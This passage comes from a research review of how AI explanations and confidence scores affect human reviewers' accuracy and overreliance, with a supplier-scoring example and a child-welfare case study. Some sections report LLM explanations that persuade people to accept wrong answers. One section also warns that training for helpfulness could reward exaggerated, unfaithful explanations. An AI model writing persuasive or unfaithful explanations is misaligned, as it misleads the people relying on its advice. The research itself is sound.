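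The company could still lose money. Suppose the three new correct decisions each kept a sound supplier, saving $100,000, and the three new mistakes each kept a bad one, costing $400,000. At these costs, the same as earlier, the company would be $900,000 worse off. Experiments should therefore report accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

An explanation's effects on confidence and time also matter. A buyer who feels sure may not check the delivery records, so confidence is useful only if it is higher for correct decisions than for mistakes. The company also pays for the time spent reading an explanation, and the case stays open meanwhile.

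### Confidence scores and early explanations

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. The workers made their own prediction first, then chose between it and a model's. Some also saw the model's confidence, expressed as how often it was right about similar people. Those who did relied on the model more than the others when its confidence was above 80%, but not when it was lower, so their trust matched the model's reliability better.

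The workers' final decisions were no more accurate, probably because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. Even when the model's confidence was low, the workers' own predictions were no better than the model's. Similarly, a buyer who learns that a score is doubtful needs other evidence to improve on it.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence figure with a bar chart of each input's contribution. They found no effect on trust or accuracy, but only nine people saw the chart, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

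In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger study, with 1,626 people. They had noticed that in earlier experiments where explanations seemed to help, the AI was much more accurate than people, so anything that made people more likely to follow its advice would raise their accuracy. In one experiment, people judged deceptive reviews correctly 51% of the time alone and 75% with explained AI advice, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

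Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted influential words or sentences. For the logic questions, the explanations were one- or two-sentence arguments based on a test-preparation book. The book explained only the correct answers, so the researchers wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong ones.

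People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either unaided people or the AI alone in all three tasks. On beer reviews they reached 89% accuracy, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for unaided people. Explanations added no significant improvement in any task. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On book reviews it helped even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy for people to spot.

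Participants still liked some of the explanations. One version argued for the AI's most likely answer and, when the AI was unsure, for the second most likely answer too. On the logic questions, 63% of the people who saw this version found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Averages across many experiments

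The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects in standard deviations so that experiments with different scales could be compared. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference.

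Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an earlier study in which an AI was 73% accurate at both detecting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. People judged 55% of the reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. They classified 81% of the bird pictures correctly alone and 90% with the AI.

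Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment. If so, a company may gain more from buyers who know the trade than from better AI explanations.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, measured what explanations add to AI advice. Across 27 articles, people who received explained advice did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. But they did better than people who received the same kind of advice without explanations by only 0.09 standard deviations, in a comparison of 7,706 participants. In the beer experiment, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so a gain of 0.09 standard deviations would be less than half a percentage point, or about one more correct decision in every 200.

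Even that may be too high. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for example from how they assigned people to groups or chose which results to report. In studies with a low risk, it was only 0.05, which could be due to chance. Haag found no significant difference between lists of contributing inputs, counterfactuals and similar past cases. These are mostly older forms of explanation, so the result may not apply to explanations written by a language model.

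*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers experiments with AI that generates text or images. AI agents search for new papers, extract the results and update the analysis, which included 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies did not test the AI by itself.

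In this analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. This seems to conflict with Haag's result, but the comparison is weaker because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in many other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the link may not be causal, and they tested many such links without correcting for the number of tests. Even if explanations caused the larger gain, they could have done so by making people follow an AI that was better than they were.

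### Neutral and persuasive prose

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations written by a language model. Of the 320 participants recruited online, half predicted whether someone earned more than a certain amount, and half predicted whether a secondary school student would pass a class. They saw a table of facts about each person, such as age and education, along with a prediction from GPT-4o.

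A quarter of the participants saw only the facts and the prediction. The rest also read an explanation from GPT-4o, which was told to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. There were eight groups of 40 people. After six practice cases, each participant decided 20 cases, rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 7, and learned whether they had been right. In the sets the cases came from, GPT-4o's predictions were correct for roughly 67% to 69% of the students and 72% to 76% of the incomes.

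Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of presentation (p = 0.44), although Marusich and colleagues had expected persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. A small effect is still possible, because with 80 people per presentation, 20 decisions each and accuracy of around 70%, chance alone could shift the difference between two groups by about three percentage points in either direction.

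People followed the AI significantly more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. Persuasive explanations had a weaker effect, which fell just short of significance. Extremely persuasive explanations increased agreement the least, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. A company that wants buyers to agree with its scores might therefore do better with a calm, factual tone, so neutral wording is a poor safeguard against overreliance.

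To find out why accuracy had not changed, the researchers separated the cases GPT-4o got right from those it got wrong. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right, so they could recognise some of its mistakes. People who also saw explanations followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and much of the increase came from the wrong ones. This is the pattern in the supplier table. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs confirmation, but Bansal and colleagues had found a similar pattern in two of their three tasks.

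Marusich and colleagues found no evidence that explanations changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. People took longest to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations. The explanations appeared word by word, and timing began only when the last word appeared, so the measured times exclude most of the reading and are too low for all three styles.

About 30% of the people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than GPT-4o on their 20 cases, compared with 31% of those who read neutral explanations, 23% of those who read persuasive ones and 24% of those who read extremely persuasive ones. These differences could be due to chance. Everyone received $5 however well they did, so they had less reason than a buyer to check a doubtful prediction.

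*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar result, although its statistics imply only about 27 participants. People answered difficult questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, although they had become more confident. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so they would probably have done much better by always following it.

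GPT-4o is now far behind the best models. Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with newer models and found them similar enough to expect the same results, but they did not test them on people. Following the advice of a more accurate model would lead to the right decision more often. If the model were right about 95 suppliers in 100, a buyer who always agreed would make only five mistakes. But catching those five would be the main reason to have a buyer, and a model that writes better might produce more convincing explanations for its wrong recommendations.

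### Whether the explanation contains anything new

An explanation can improve a decision only if it gives people useful information they had not already worked out. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses this idea to reanalyse two earlier experiments. It compares how well an ideal decision-maker could do with people's unaided answers alone and with those answers plus the explanations. If the results are nearly equal, the explanations contain little useful information that people had missed.

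In the experiment on detecting deceptive text, all three kinds of explanation helped people decide. Explanations helped little in the other experiment, where people judged whether a text was positive or negative. The reanalysis found that these explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own answers reflected. For example, readers can recognize the word "awful" as a sign of a negative review without an AI highlighting it.

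The paper suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that provide what they lack. A company could ask its buyers to judge some past cases from the supplier's file alone. The buyers would probably notice a run of disputes, but not that the company had given disputes more weight in June.

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), thirty people judged whether GPT-4o's plans for a robot moving balls between rooms were correct. They judged 76% of plans correctly without explanations and 88% with them. The explanations included whether the plan worked and, if not, what was wrong with it. People without explanations learned whether the plan worked only after deciding, so the gain came at least partly from being given the answer.

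The explanations did not significantly increase people's trust in the planner, even though people judged its plans more accurately with them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have shown people the planner's limits. Half of its plans were wrong, so more trust would not have been an improvement.

### Training explanations on people's decisions

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write explanations that help readers decide correctly. Language models usually learn to give correct answers or to write text that people like. In this study, readers had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a short text.

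Researchers started with 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT, and had GPT-5.4 summarise each post and write a new one from the summary. They then asked three language models to explain what to look for in these texts. The explanations were short lists of clues, such as informal words or neatly balanced phrases, and did not identify who had written the text. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions with the help of these clues. They were right 51.3% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

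The researchers used those decisions to train a simulator, a set of five small neural networks that predicts how likely readers are to choose each answer after seeing a given text and explanation. They tested it on pairs of explanations for texts it had not seen. It identified the explanation that had led to more correct decisions in about 64% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

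The simulator then served as a stand-in for readers while an open-weight language model, Qwen 3.6 27B, learned to write better explanations. In each round, Qwen wrote eight explanations of a text whose author the researchers knew. The simulator estimated the chance that a reader would answer correctly after seeing each one, and the training gave each explanation this reward:

reward = log(chance that the reader decides correctly)

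The training then made Qwen more likely to write explanations like those with the highest rewards, with small penalties for length and for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The logarithm sharply reduces the reward for seriously misleading explanations. Lowering a reader's chance from 20% to 10% loses as much reward as lowering it from 80% to 40%.

Finally, Shu and colleagues tested the result on 1,277 new participants. They assigned each person at random to one of seven conditions: no explanation, the trained explanations, or one of five alternatives. In total, the participants made 14,789 decisions about texts that the researchers had not used in training. These are the estimated accuracies:

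| Explanation | All texts | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Five alternatives | 51.2% to 55.2% | 59.9% to 63.3% | Below 50% |
| Trained on human decisions | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

The alternatives made people better at recognising human writing but left their accuracy on AI writing below 50%, probably because the explanations tended to point out signs of human authorship, whoever had written the text. The researchers used a language model to judge the explanations of AI texts. It classified fewer than 40% of the alternatives' explanations as pointing to features that people associate with AI, compared with 81% of the trained explanations.

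One alternative used 18,891 choices people made about which of two explanations they preferred. Its readers recognised AI texts no better than chance, so asking buyers which explanation they like is a poor way to choose one. Another alternative replaced the human decisions with simulated ones from a language model, and its readers were right 55.2% of the time. With the original explanations, the simulated readers had been right 76.4% of the time, while real people were close to chance. Simulated decisions from a model that already recognises AI writing are therefore a poor guide to which explanations will help people who don't.

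The method also worked on a second task, in which people read speeches from the US Congress and judged whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. Their accuracy was 50.7% without explanations, 51.2% with explanations from a carefully prompted model, and 61.7% with explanations from a model trained using the method. The gain is therefore not limited to Reddit posts, though both tasks used short texts, and people did little better than chance without explanations.

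### How far the result applies to trust decisions

Shu and colleagues, who rewarded explanations for leading readers to the truth, provide the best evidence here that written explanations can make people more accurate. Marusich and colleagues found no such gain, but their explanations supported whatever GPT-4o had predicted, so readers got a plausible argument whether the prediction was right or wrong.

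However, their experiment does not show whether the explanations improved people's judgement or just made them more likely to follow the model. An explanation that points to signs of AI writing nearly gives the reader the answer, and no group saw the model's answer without an explanation. People might have done as well or better if they had simply been told that the text was probably by an AI. The simulated readers' 76.4% suggests that the model could have outperformed the people it was helping. Shu and colleagues also do not report how people did when the trained explanations pointed to the wrong answer, and those cases would matter most to a buyer.

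A company would also need to know the right decision in each training case, but it rarely knows this for suppliers it has suspended. If it trained only on suppliers it had kept, it would learn little about wrongful suspensions. It would need many decisions too. Ten buyers each judging ten suppliers a day would take about ten months to make as many decisions as the volunteers did.

The volunteers were close to guessing without help, so they had a lot of room to improve. Experienced buyers already know something about their suppliers, so they might gain less, or a persuasive clue might lead them to drop a correct judgement.

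This kind of training also does not reward faithfulness. If readers made better decisions after seeing an exaggerated account of a supplier's disputes, the training would encourage exaggeration. That might be tolerable for clues about a Reddit post, but a supplier is entitled to expect that the stated reasons for its suspension are the real ones. A company could pursue both faithfulness and better decisions by rejecting any explanation that does not match the attribution, then training the model to choose the most helpful wording from the rest. It would also have to reward correct decisions rather than agreement with the score, because rewarding agreement could train the model to talk buyers into accepting the score.

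### Explaining doubt, and explanations that mislead

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness and plausibility from its utility, which is whether it helps readers reach their goal. GPT-4o's neutral explanations were plausible enough to make people follow the model more often, but they had no measurable utility. The trained explanations had utility, but their training did not ensure that they were faithful.

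Sun's thesis on automated fact-checking covers explanations of both a model's verdicts and its uncertainty. For the supplier, an explanation of the verdict would be that the score fell because disputes increased and the company gave them more weight. An explanation of the uncertainty might be that most of the new disputes came from one customer, and that an independent inspection had found nothing wrong with the goods. This second explanation shows the buyer where the score might be wrong and whom to call.

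The second kind could address a weakness in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where people learned how confident the model was but had little else to go on. Buyers can take a percentage as a reason to be careful, but a stated source of doubt also gives them an idea of what to check. None of the experiments above tested such a sentence on people making trust decisions, so a company would have to find out whether its buyers investigate the doubt or just become more hesitant.

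Explanations can also support wrong answers. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports a study in which more than 200 participants trusted wrong answers with misleading explanations almost as much as correct answers with honest ones. A company therefore cannot rely on its buyers' trust to identify sound explanations.

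## Experiments on unfamiliar cases and wrong scores

Companies most often defend human review for novel and complex cases, where a scoring system can give a wrong score with high confidence. This defence depends on reviewers noticing when a case is unusual and then departing from the score by about the right amount. Most experiments on this had online volunteers price flats or predict what defendants would do, so the results are indirect evidence about buyers.

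### A flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, like the supplier's score. The researchers varied whether participants saw the model's weights or only its predictions, and whether the model used two or eight facts about each flat.

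The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the flat had, so it overpriced flats with an odd layout. After ten ordinary flats, participants priced two odd ones: a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, then an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who had the model were more accurate on the ordinary flats than those who didn't, although they would have done better still by copying its predictions. On the real odd flat, people with the model corrected part of its error but were less accurate than people without it. Those who saw the weights did worst, and they also stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the invented flat. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results.

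Seeing the weights of the two-fact model made people better at predicting its estimates, but that is a different skill from noticing a flat that the model cannot price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat's strange layout.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the flats before they knew there would be a model, then revised their estimates. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than people who did not. Pricing first may have made them look at each flat properly, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to price first or later, and also changed other parts of the procedure.

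The fourth experiment gives stronger evidence that a simple warning helps. About half of its 800 participants saw a message in red saying that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw it moved further from the inflated prices, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference for them. However, the researchers already knew which flats were odd when they wrote the message, whereas a company would need a novelty check to find them.

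### Correcting every case by the same amount

A reviewer who distrusts the model can still correct it badly. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested whether people adjust an AI's predictions more when a case lies outside the data the AI learned from. People did not increase their adjustments enough for such cases. Those who faced a mixture of usual and unusual cases ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those who faced only one kind.

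In a second experiment, a warning on unusual cases reduced this distance by 35% on average, an endorsement on usual ones reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%. If the figures from the two experiments can be combined, people who saw both messages would still be about 1.2 to 1.4 times as far off as people who saw only one kind of case. A third experiment in *Warnings and Endorsements* found that the messages also helped with cases only slightly outside the range of the training data. This matters for suppliers because few suppliers are as obviously unusual as a flat with three bathrooms and one bedroom.

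A graded score can replace the two messages. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) reports a user study in which health applications showed how well each input matched familiar data. When the match was poor, participants trusted the result less and were less willing to base a medical decision on it.

### Young defendants and short biographies

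Covariate shift occurs when the inputs a model receives differ from those it was trained on. Chiang and Yin (2021) studied how people rely on models under this shift in *You'd Better Stop!*. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) also studied this in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, and created the shift deliberately. They trained two models on defendants aged about 25 or over, then tested them on younger defendants as well. One model predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and the other predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They trained a third model to recognise professions from long biographies and included short ones in the test.

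Each task had 1,296 participants, who judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases each. The table shows how accurate people and the models were on their own:

| Task | Familiar cases: people / AI | Unfamiliar cases: people / AI |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% / 68.4% | 55.9% / 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% / 65.5% | 54.5% / 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% / 84.1% | 68.4% / 76.6% |

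People with AI help were less accurate than the AI alone on familiar cases in all three tasks. They roughly matched the AI on young defendants, but no form of help made them significantly more accurate than it, and they remained less accurate on short biographies.

People caught up with the AI mainly because the AI got worse. In the first task, the AI's accuracy fell by 13.4 percentage points on young defendants, while unaided people's accuracy fell by 5. Both were then close to the 50% expected from guessing. A case that is new to the model may also be hard for the reviewer, and if it is, sending it to a person does little to improve accuracy.

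Liu and colleagues also found that, in the release task, people agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones. They took this as a sign that people could recognise the AI's mistakes. But the decisions of participants who never saw the predictions showed the same pattern. At least part of the difference must therefore come from people's own views of young defendants, which happened to differ from the model's, so it is weak evidence that anyone noticed the model was unreliable for these defendants.

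People who saw the AI's predictions accepted its mistakes about as often with short biographies as with long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may turn to the AI when a text is too short for them to judge confidently. A buyer with little information about a new supplier could do the same, although the score may also be based on less information.

Some participants could change a defendant's age or record and see how the prediction changed. These interactive explanations made people no more accurate than fixed ones did, and no less likely to accept wrong predictions. Participants who used them took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others. They found the AI's help more useful when judging defendants, but in the reoffending task they were more likely to name race and sex as important to their decisions.

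In pilot interviews, one participant objected that the model treated a violent charge as a sign that the defendant would comply. Liu and colleagues think the pattern may be real, because people facing serious consequences may be more careful. A buyer who sees an odd-looking reason therefore has good cause to investigate, but little basis for overruling the score on that reason alone.

The participants were not judges and had only a few facts about each defendant, whereas a buyer can telephone the supplier for more information. But experience may not be enough protection against bad predictions. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), researchers who have studied safety-critical work since 2020 report that bad AI predictions tend to make experts perform worse.

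A company could measure how its buyers' errors and the score's errors relate in past cases and weight the two judgements accordingly, but weights that suit its usual suppliers may fail on a new kind of supplier. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested this approach by fitting a formula that combined human and AI predictions on all topics except one, then applying it to the topic left out. For some topics the formula worked as well as one fitted to the topic itself, and for one group of questions about prices it worked better. But the relationship between human and AI predictions could change from topic to topic in ways that were hard to anticipate.

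### When checking is worth the effort

A buyer who receives a score with an explanation can accept the score, use the explanation to check it, or investigate the supplier from scratch. Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose between such options by weighing effort against benefit. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking the AI's answer easier than solving the problem alone, and when being right matters enough to justify the effort of checking.

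Vasconcelos and Jörke tested when explanations reduce overreliance by having a simulated AI help people find the exit of a maze. Solving a large maze takes time, but people can quickly see whether a marked route crosses a wall. By varying the effort and reward involved, the researchers found situations in which explanations reduced overreliance. They also used a method from psychology that measures how much reward people will give up to avoid mental effort to put a value on different explanations.

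This may explain why so many explanations in earlier experiments failed to improve decisions. Highlighted words show what influenced a model's classification of a review, but the reader still has to work out whether the review is deceptive. A reader can check a route through a maze on the page, but needs records kept elsewhere to check an explanation of a supplier's score.

Suppose that one suspension in ten would be a mistake, that checking the disputes would reveal 80% of these mistakes, and that each mistake costs $100,000. Each check is then worth $8,000 to the company on average. But if a check takes two hours, a buyer with thirty files to clear may have little reason to do it, because the buyer would fall behind and nobody is likely to find out that a suspended supplier was sound. An explanation that lists the disputed orders and the customers who complained might cut the check to ten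 minutes. The company could also give buyers credit for the mistakes they find, so that they benefit more from checking.

In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people also make less effort when an AI seems confident. This is harmless when its confidence is justified. But when the system gives a novel supplier a wrong score with high confidence, the buyer takes the least care over a file that especially needs checking.

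Feedback on past decisions could correct this, but buyers get little of it. Lu and Yin (2021) found in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* that people with little feedback judge a model partly by whether it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. A score can pass that test by being right about obvious suppliers, but this is almost no evidence that it will be right about unfamiliar ones.

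### Judging the case before seeing the score

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) made people commit to a judgement before they saw an AI's advice. This is one of several cognitive forcing techniques, which interrupt the habit of accepting advice without thinking. It can reduce overreliance, but it takes more effort and people like it less.

A more recent study supports the idea that early reading matters. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people used it to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. People who kept few of the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start. Those who kept many often skipped that step and copied whole passages. Some of them hesitated over an error, asked the chatbot about it, and then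 accepted it anyway. A buyer who doubts a score should therefore check the delivery records, since a chatbot that explains the score may repeat the score's error.

The study shows a correlation, which may exist because careful people do both things. An early judgement is also not always an advantage. Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. A buyer who has already written "keep this supplier" may defend that view against a correct score. On ordinary cases, where the score is usually more accurate than the buyer, judging first could make decisions worse.

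The extra effort is easiest to justify when the stakes are high. In the earlier calculation, each additional percentage point of bad suppliers caught saves 0.15 × 0.01 × $400,000 = $600 per review. If judging first adds $500 to the cost of a review, catching one more percentage point covers that cost. If losses were a hundred times smaller, catching every bad supplier that reviews now miss would save only $120 per review, less than the added $500.

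### Evidence without a recommendation

Another design gives the reviewer evidence for and against each option but no recommendation. For the supplier, the screen might list unchanged punctuality and a clean inspection as reasons to keep it, and the rise in disputes as a reason to suspend it. The buyer has no answer to copy and must decide how much each fact matters.

The designer still has a lot of influence. A screen that always shows three facts for and three against will make a clearly unsuitable supplier look like a borderline case, and a fact that nobody includes cannot affect the decision. The buyer also loses the benefit of the score in the many cases where it is more accurate than the buyer's own judgment.

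Two of the earlier experiments came close to this design. Bansal and colleagues tested arguments for two answers, but these didn't clearly improve accuracy, and neither did the clues that Shu and colleagues used at first. Removing the recommendation therefore isn't enough unless the evidence helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

A company can also show a less precise version of the score. In a randomised experiment by Hoong, loan specialists assessed applications with an AI's exact risk score, a coarser version of it, or no score. They made better decisions with the coarse version than with the exact score or no score. This evidence is unusually relevant because the participants worked in lending and the advice was a risk score.

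For the supplier, the company could similarly replace the score of 76 with a band such as "below average". It could not simply set the boundary at its suspension limit of 80, because the experiment's cut-off came from a theory of how people use such signals. The specialists also differed considerably in how they decided, so adapting the bands to each person could improve results further once the company had enough of their past decisions.

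### Responding to too much or too little trust

The designs so far treat all reviewers alike. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot testbed that responds to each user individually. It keeps two estimates between 0 and 1, one of how much the user trusts the chatbot and one of how trustworthy the chatbot is. The trust estimate depends mostly on whether the user accepts the chatbot's answers and partly on the user's ratings.

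The testbed subtracts the second estimate from the first. If the result is above a small threshold, the user has too much trust, so the screen shows a warning to verify the output and the chatbot receives a prompt to explain its limits. If it is below the negative of that threshold, the user has too little trust, so the screen shows a message that the system generally performs well, and the chatbot may receive a prompt to correct a flaw or explain more.

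In one trial, fifteen people used an AI system for tasks in hiring, finance and law, over 144 recorded steps. A hidden researcher planted faults in the answers, rated how serious they were, and chose the prompts. The trial therefore shows what happened after these interventions, but not whether software could recognise misplaced trust on its own.

People often failed to react to faults. Their estimated trust did not change after 16 of the 25 recorded faults. The written warning also had little effect. When it appeared without a prompt to the chatbot, trust stayed the same on 21 of the 26 steps where users trusted the system too much.

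Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap on all six occasions when users had too much trust, whereas explanations that only added context did so on one of four. But the testbed counts a correction as evidence that the chatbot is trustworthy, so its estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness rises automatically. The user's trust is then better justified, but the user is no more likely to notice the next fault.

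The starting values caused another problem. Ding and colleagues initially set the chatbot's trustworthiness at 0.925, its language model's score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge. Users' trust started at 0.658 on average, so the testbed classed all fifteen users as having too little trust before they had asked anything. In that state, it encourages people to rely on the chatbot, which would be bad advice for a case unlike anything in MMLU. Ding and colleagues now recommend starting from evidence about the task, or making no judgement until there is some.

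The researchers also set the lowest intervention threshold for legal tasks, where they considered the risk highest. But users crossed it on 64% of legal steps, compared with 82% of financial steps under a higher threshold, because the gaps in the legal tasks were smaller.

A company that wanted to adapt the idea to its buyers would face a harder version of the same problem. To know whether a buyer trusts the score of 76 too much, the company must know how reliable the score is for this supplier, which it doesn't know when the supplier is unfamiliar.

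### Arranging the supplier's file

The buyer can check some parts of the supplier's explanation more easily than others:

| Statement in the explanation | How the buyer can check it |
|---|---|
| The disputes rating fell from 80 to 60 | Match each dispute to an order and see who complained |
| Punctuality has not changed | Compare promised delivery dates with actual ones |
| The new model gives disputes more weight | Ask the scoring team when and why it changed the weights |
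| The lower rating accounts for about 8 points | Ask the scoring team to run both models on both sets of ratings |

The first check is the most useful because it could expose false complaints and change the decision. Recalculating the 8 points would confirm the arithmetic but would not help the buyer judge the complaints. None of these checks can show whether the supplier is acting in bad faith, so the explanation should not imply that they can.

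For a case with this much at stake, the file could open with the evidence and a note of anything unusual, such as a product the company has never bought before. The buyer would record a provisional decision and a reason. The file would then show the score, perhaps as a band, followed by the explanation with links to the disputed orders. It could hide the full list of weights until the buyer asked for it, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest. If the buyer changed their mind after seeing the score, they would note which fact changed it.

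If only low scorers go to review, buyers know roughly what the score is when they receive a file, so their first judgement is not independent of it. Randomly checking some high scorers, which also helps to catch gaming, would make the reason for a review harder to guess.

None of these experiments tested the whole sequence, so the company should compare it with its current screen before adopting it. It could give buyers closed cases with known outcomes, replace some scores with wrong ones, and assign the two screens at random. The results should show how many wrong scores the buyers caught, how many correct ones they overruled, and how long they spent on each case.

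## What happened where scores went to human reviewers

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault once gave professional reviewers wrong scores on real cases, which no researcher could ethically have arranged. The reviewers answer the county's child-welfare hotline and decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Their score estimates the risk to a child, so a higher number is worse. Their position is otherwise much like the buyer's, because they see a number alongside other evidence and a mistake in either direction can do lasting harm.

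### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool uses public records, such as past welfare and criminal cases, to estimate how likely each child is to go into foster care and how likely someone is to report the child again. It converts both estimates to a scale from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest figure for any child in the report. If a child's foster-care score is 18 or more, the tool flags the case for "mandatory" investigation, although the worker can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

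After the launch, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores workers saw with scores recalculated later from corrected inputs. The data cover 11,802 reports in which a worker saw a score and had a choice.

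Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the tool flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken flags, so the investigation rates for correct and mistaken flags differed by more than nine percentage points. The county would have investigated every mistakenly flagged case under full automation, so the workers prevented 43% of those investigations.

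The workers did better when the score was too low than when it was too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had understated and about 30% of the rest. They investigated about the same share of the cases that deserved a flag regardless of the displayed score, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. When the score was too high, they clearly adjusted for it only in the top band.

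The reviewers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of all cases both before and after its launch, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose corrected score met the threshold for a flag.

These results measure agreement with the corrected score, which is itself only an estimate. According to a 2019 county report, the Allegheny tool gave a child who later went into foster care a higher score than a child who did not about 72% of the time. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool in another county, cites the report.

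The investigations provide a separate check. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a welfare case for more than half of those whose displayed score understated the risk, compared with 15% of the others. The caseworkers who investigate do not see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly. But nobody knows what they would have found in the cases that hotline workers did not send for investigation.

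The study also cannot show that workers noticed the errors. Workers who read the records and ignored the score would have produced the same pattern. The recalculated scores sometimes used information that had changed since the call, such as the suspected perpetrator's identity. If investigations produced some of that information, a recalculated score could be higher partly because the worker had chosen to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores much less than the faulty queries did.

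The workers saw no explanation of the score, but they could still open the underlying records, which were correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that if an explanation had listed the tool's inputs, workers might have seen a zero where the records showed several earlier reports and discovered the fault, or they might have trusted the list and not opened the records. The study could not test which was more likely.

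### What later analyses and interviews added

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a second study of the same fault, used regression analysis and again found that workers were less likely to follow a wrong score. It also found a slight automation bias in cases where closing the file required a supervisor's approval. Even a small hurdle may therefore make people more likely to go along with a score.

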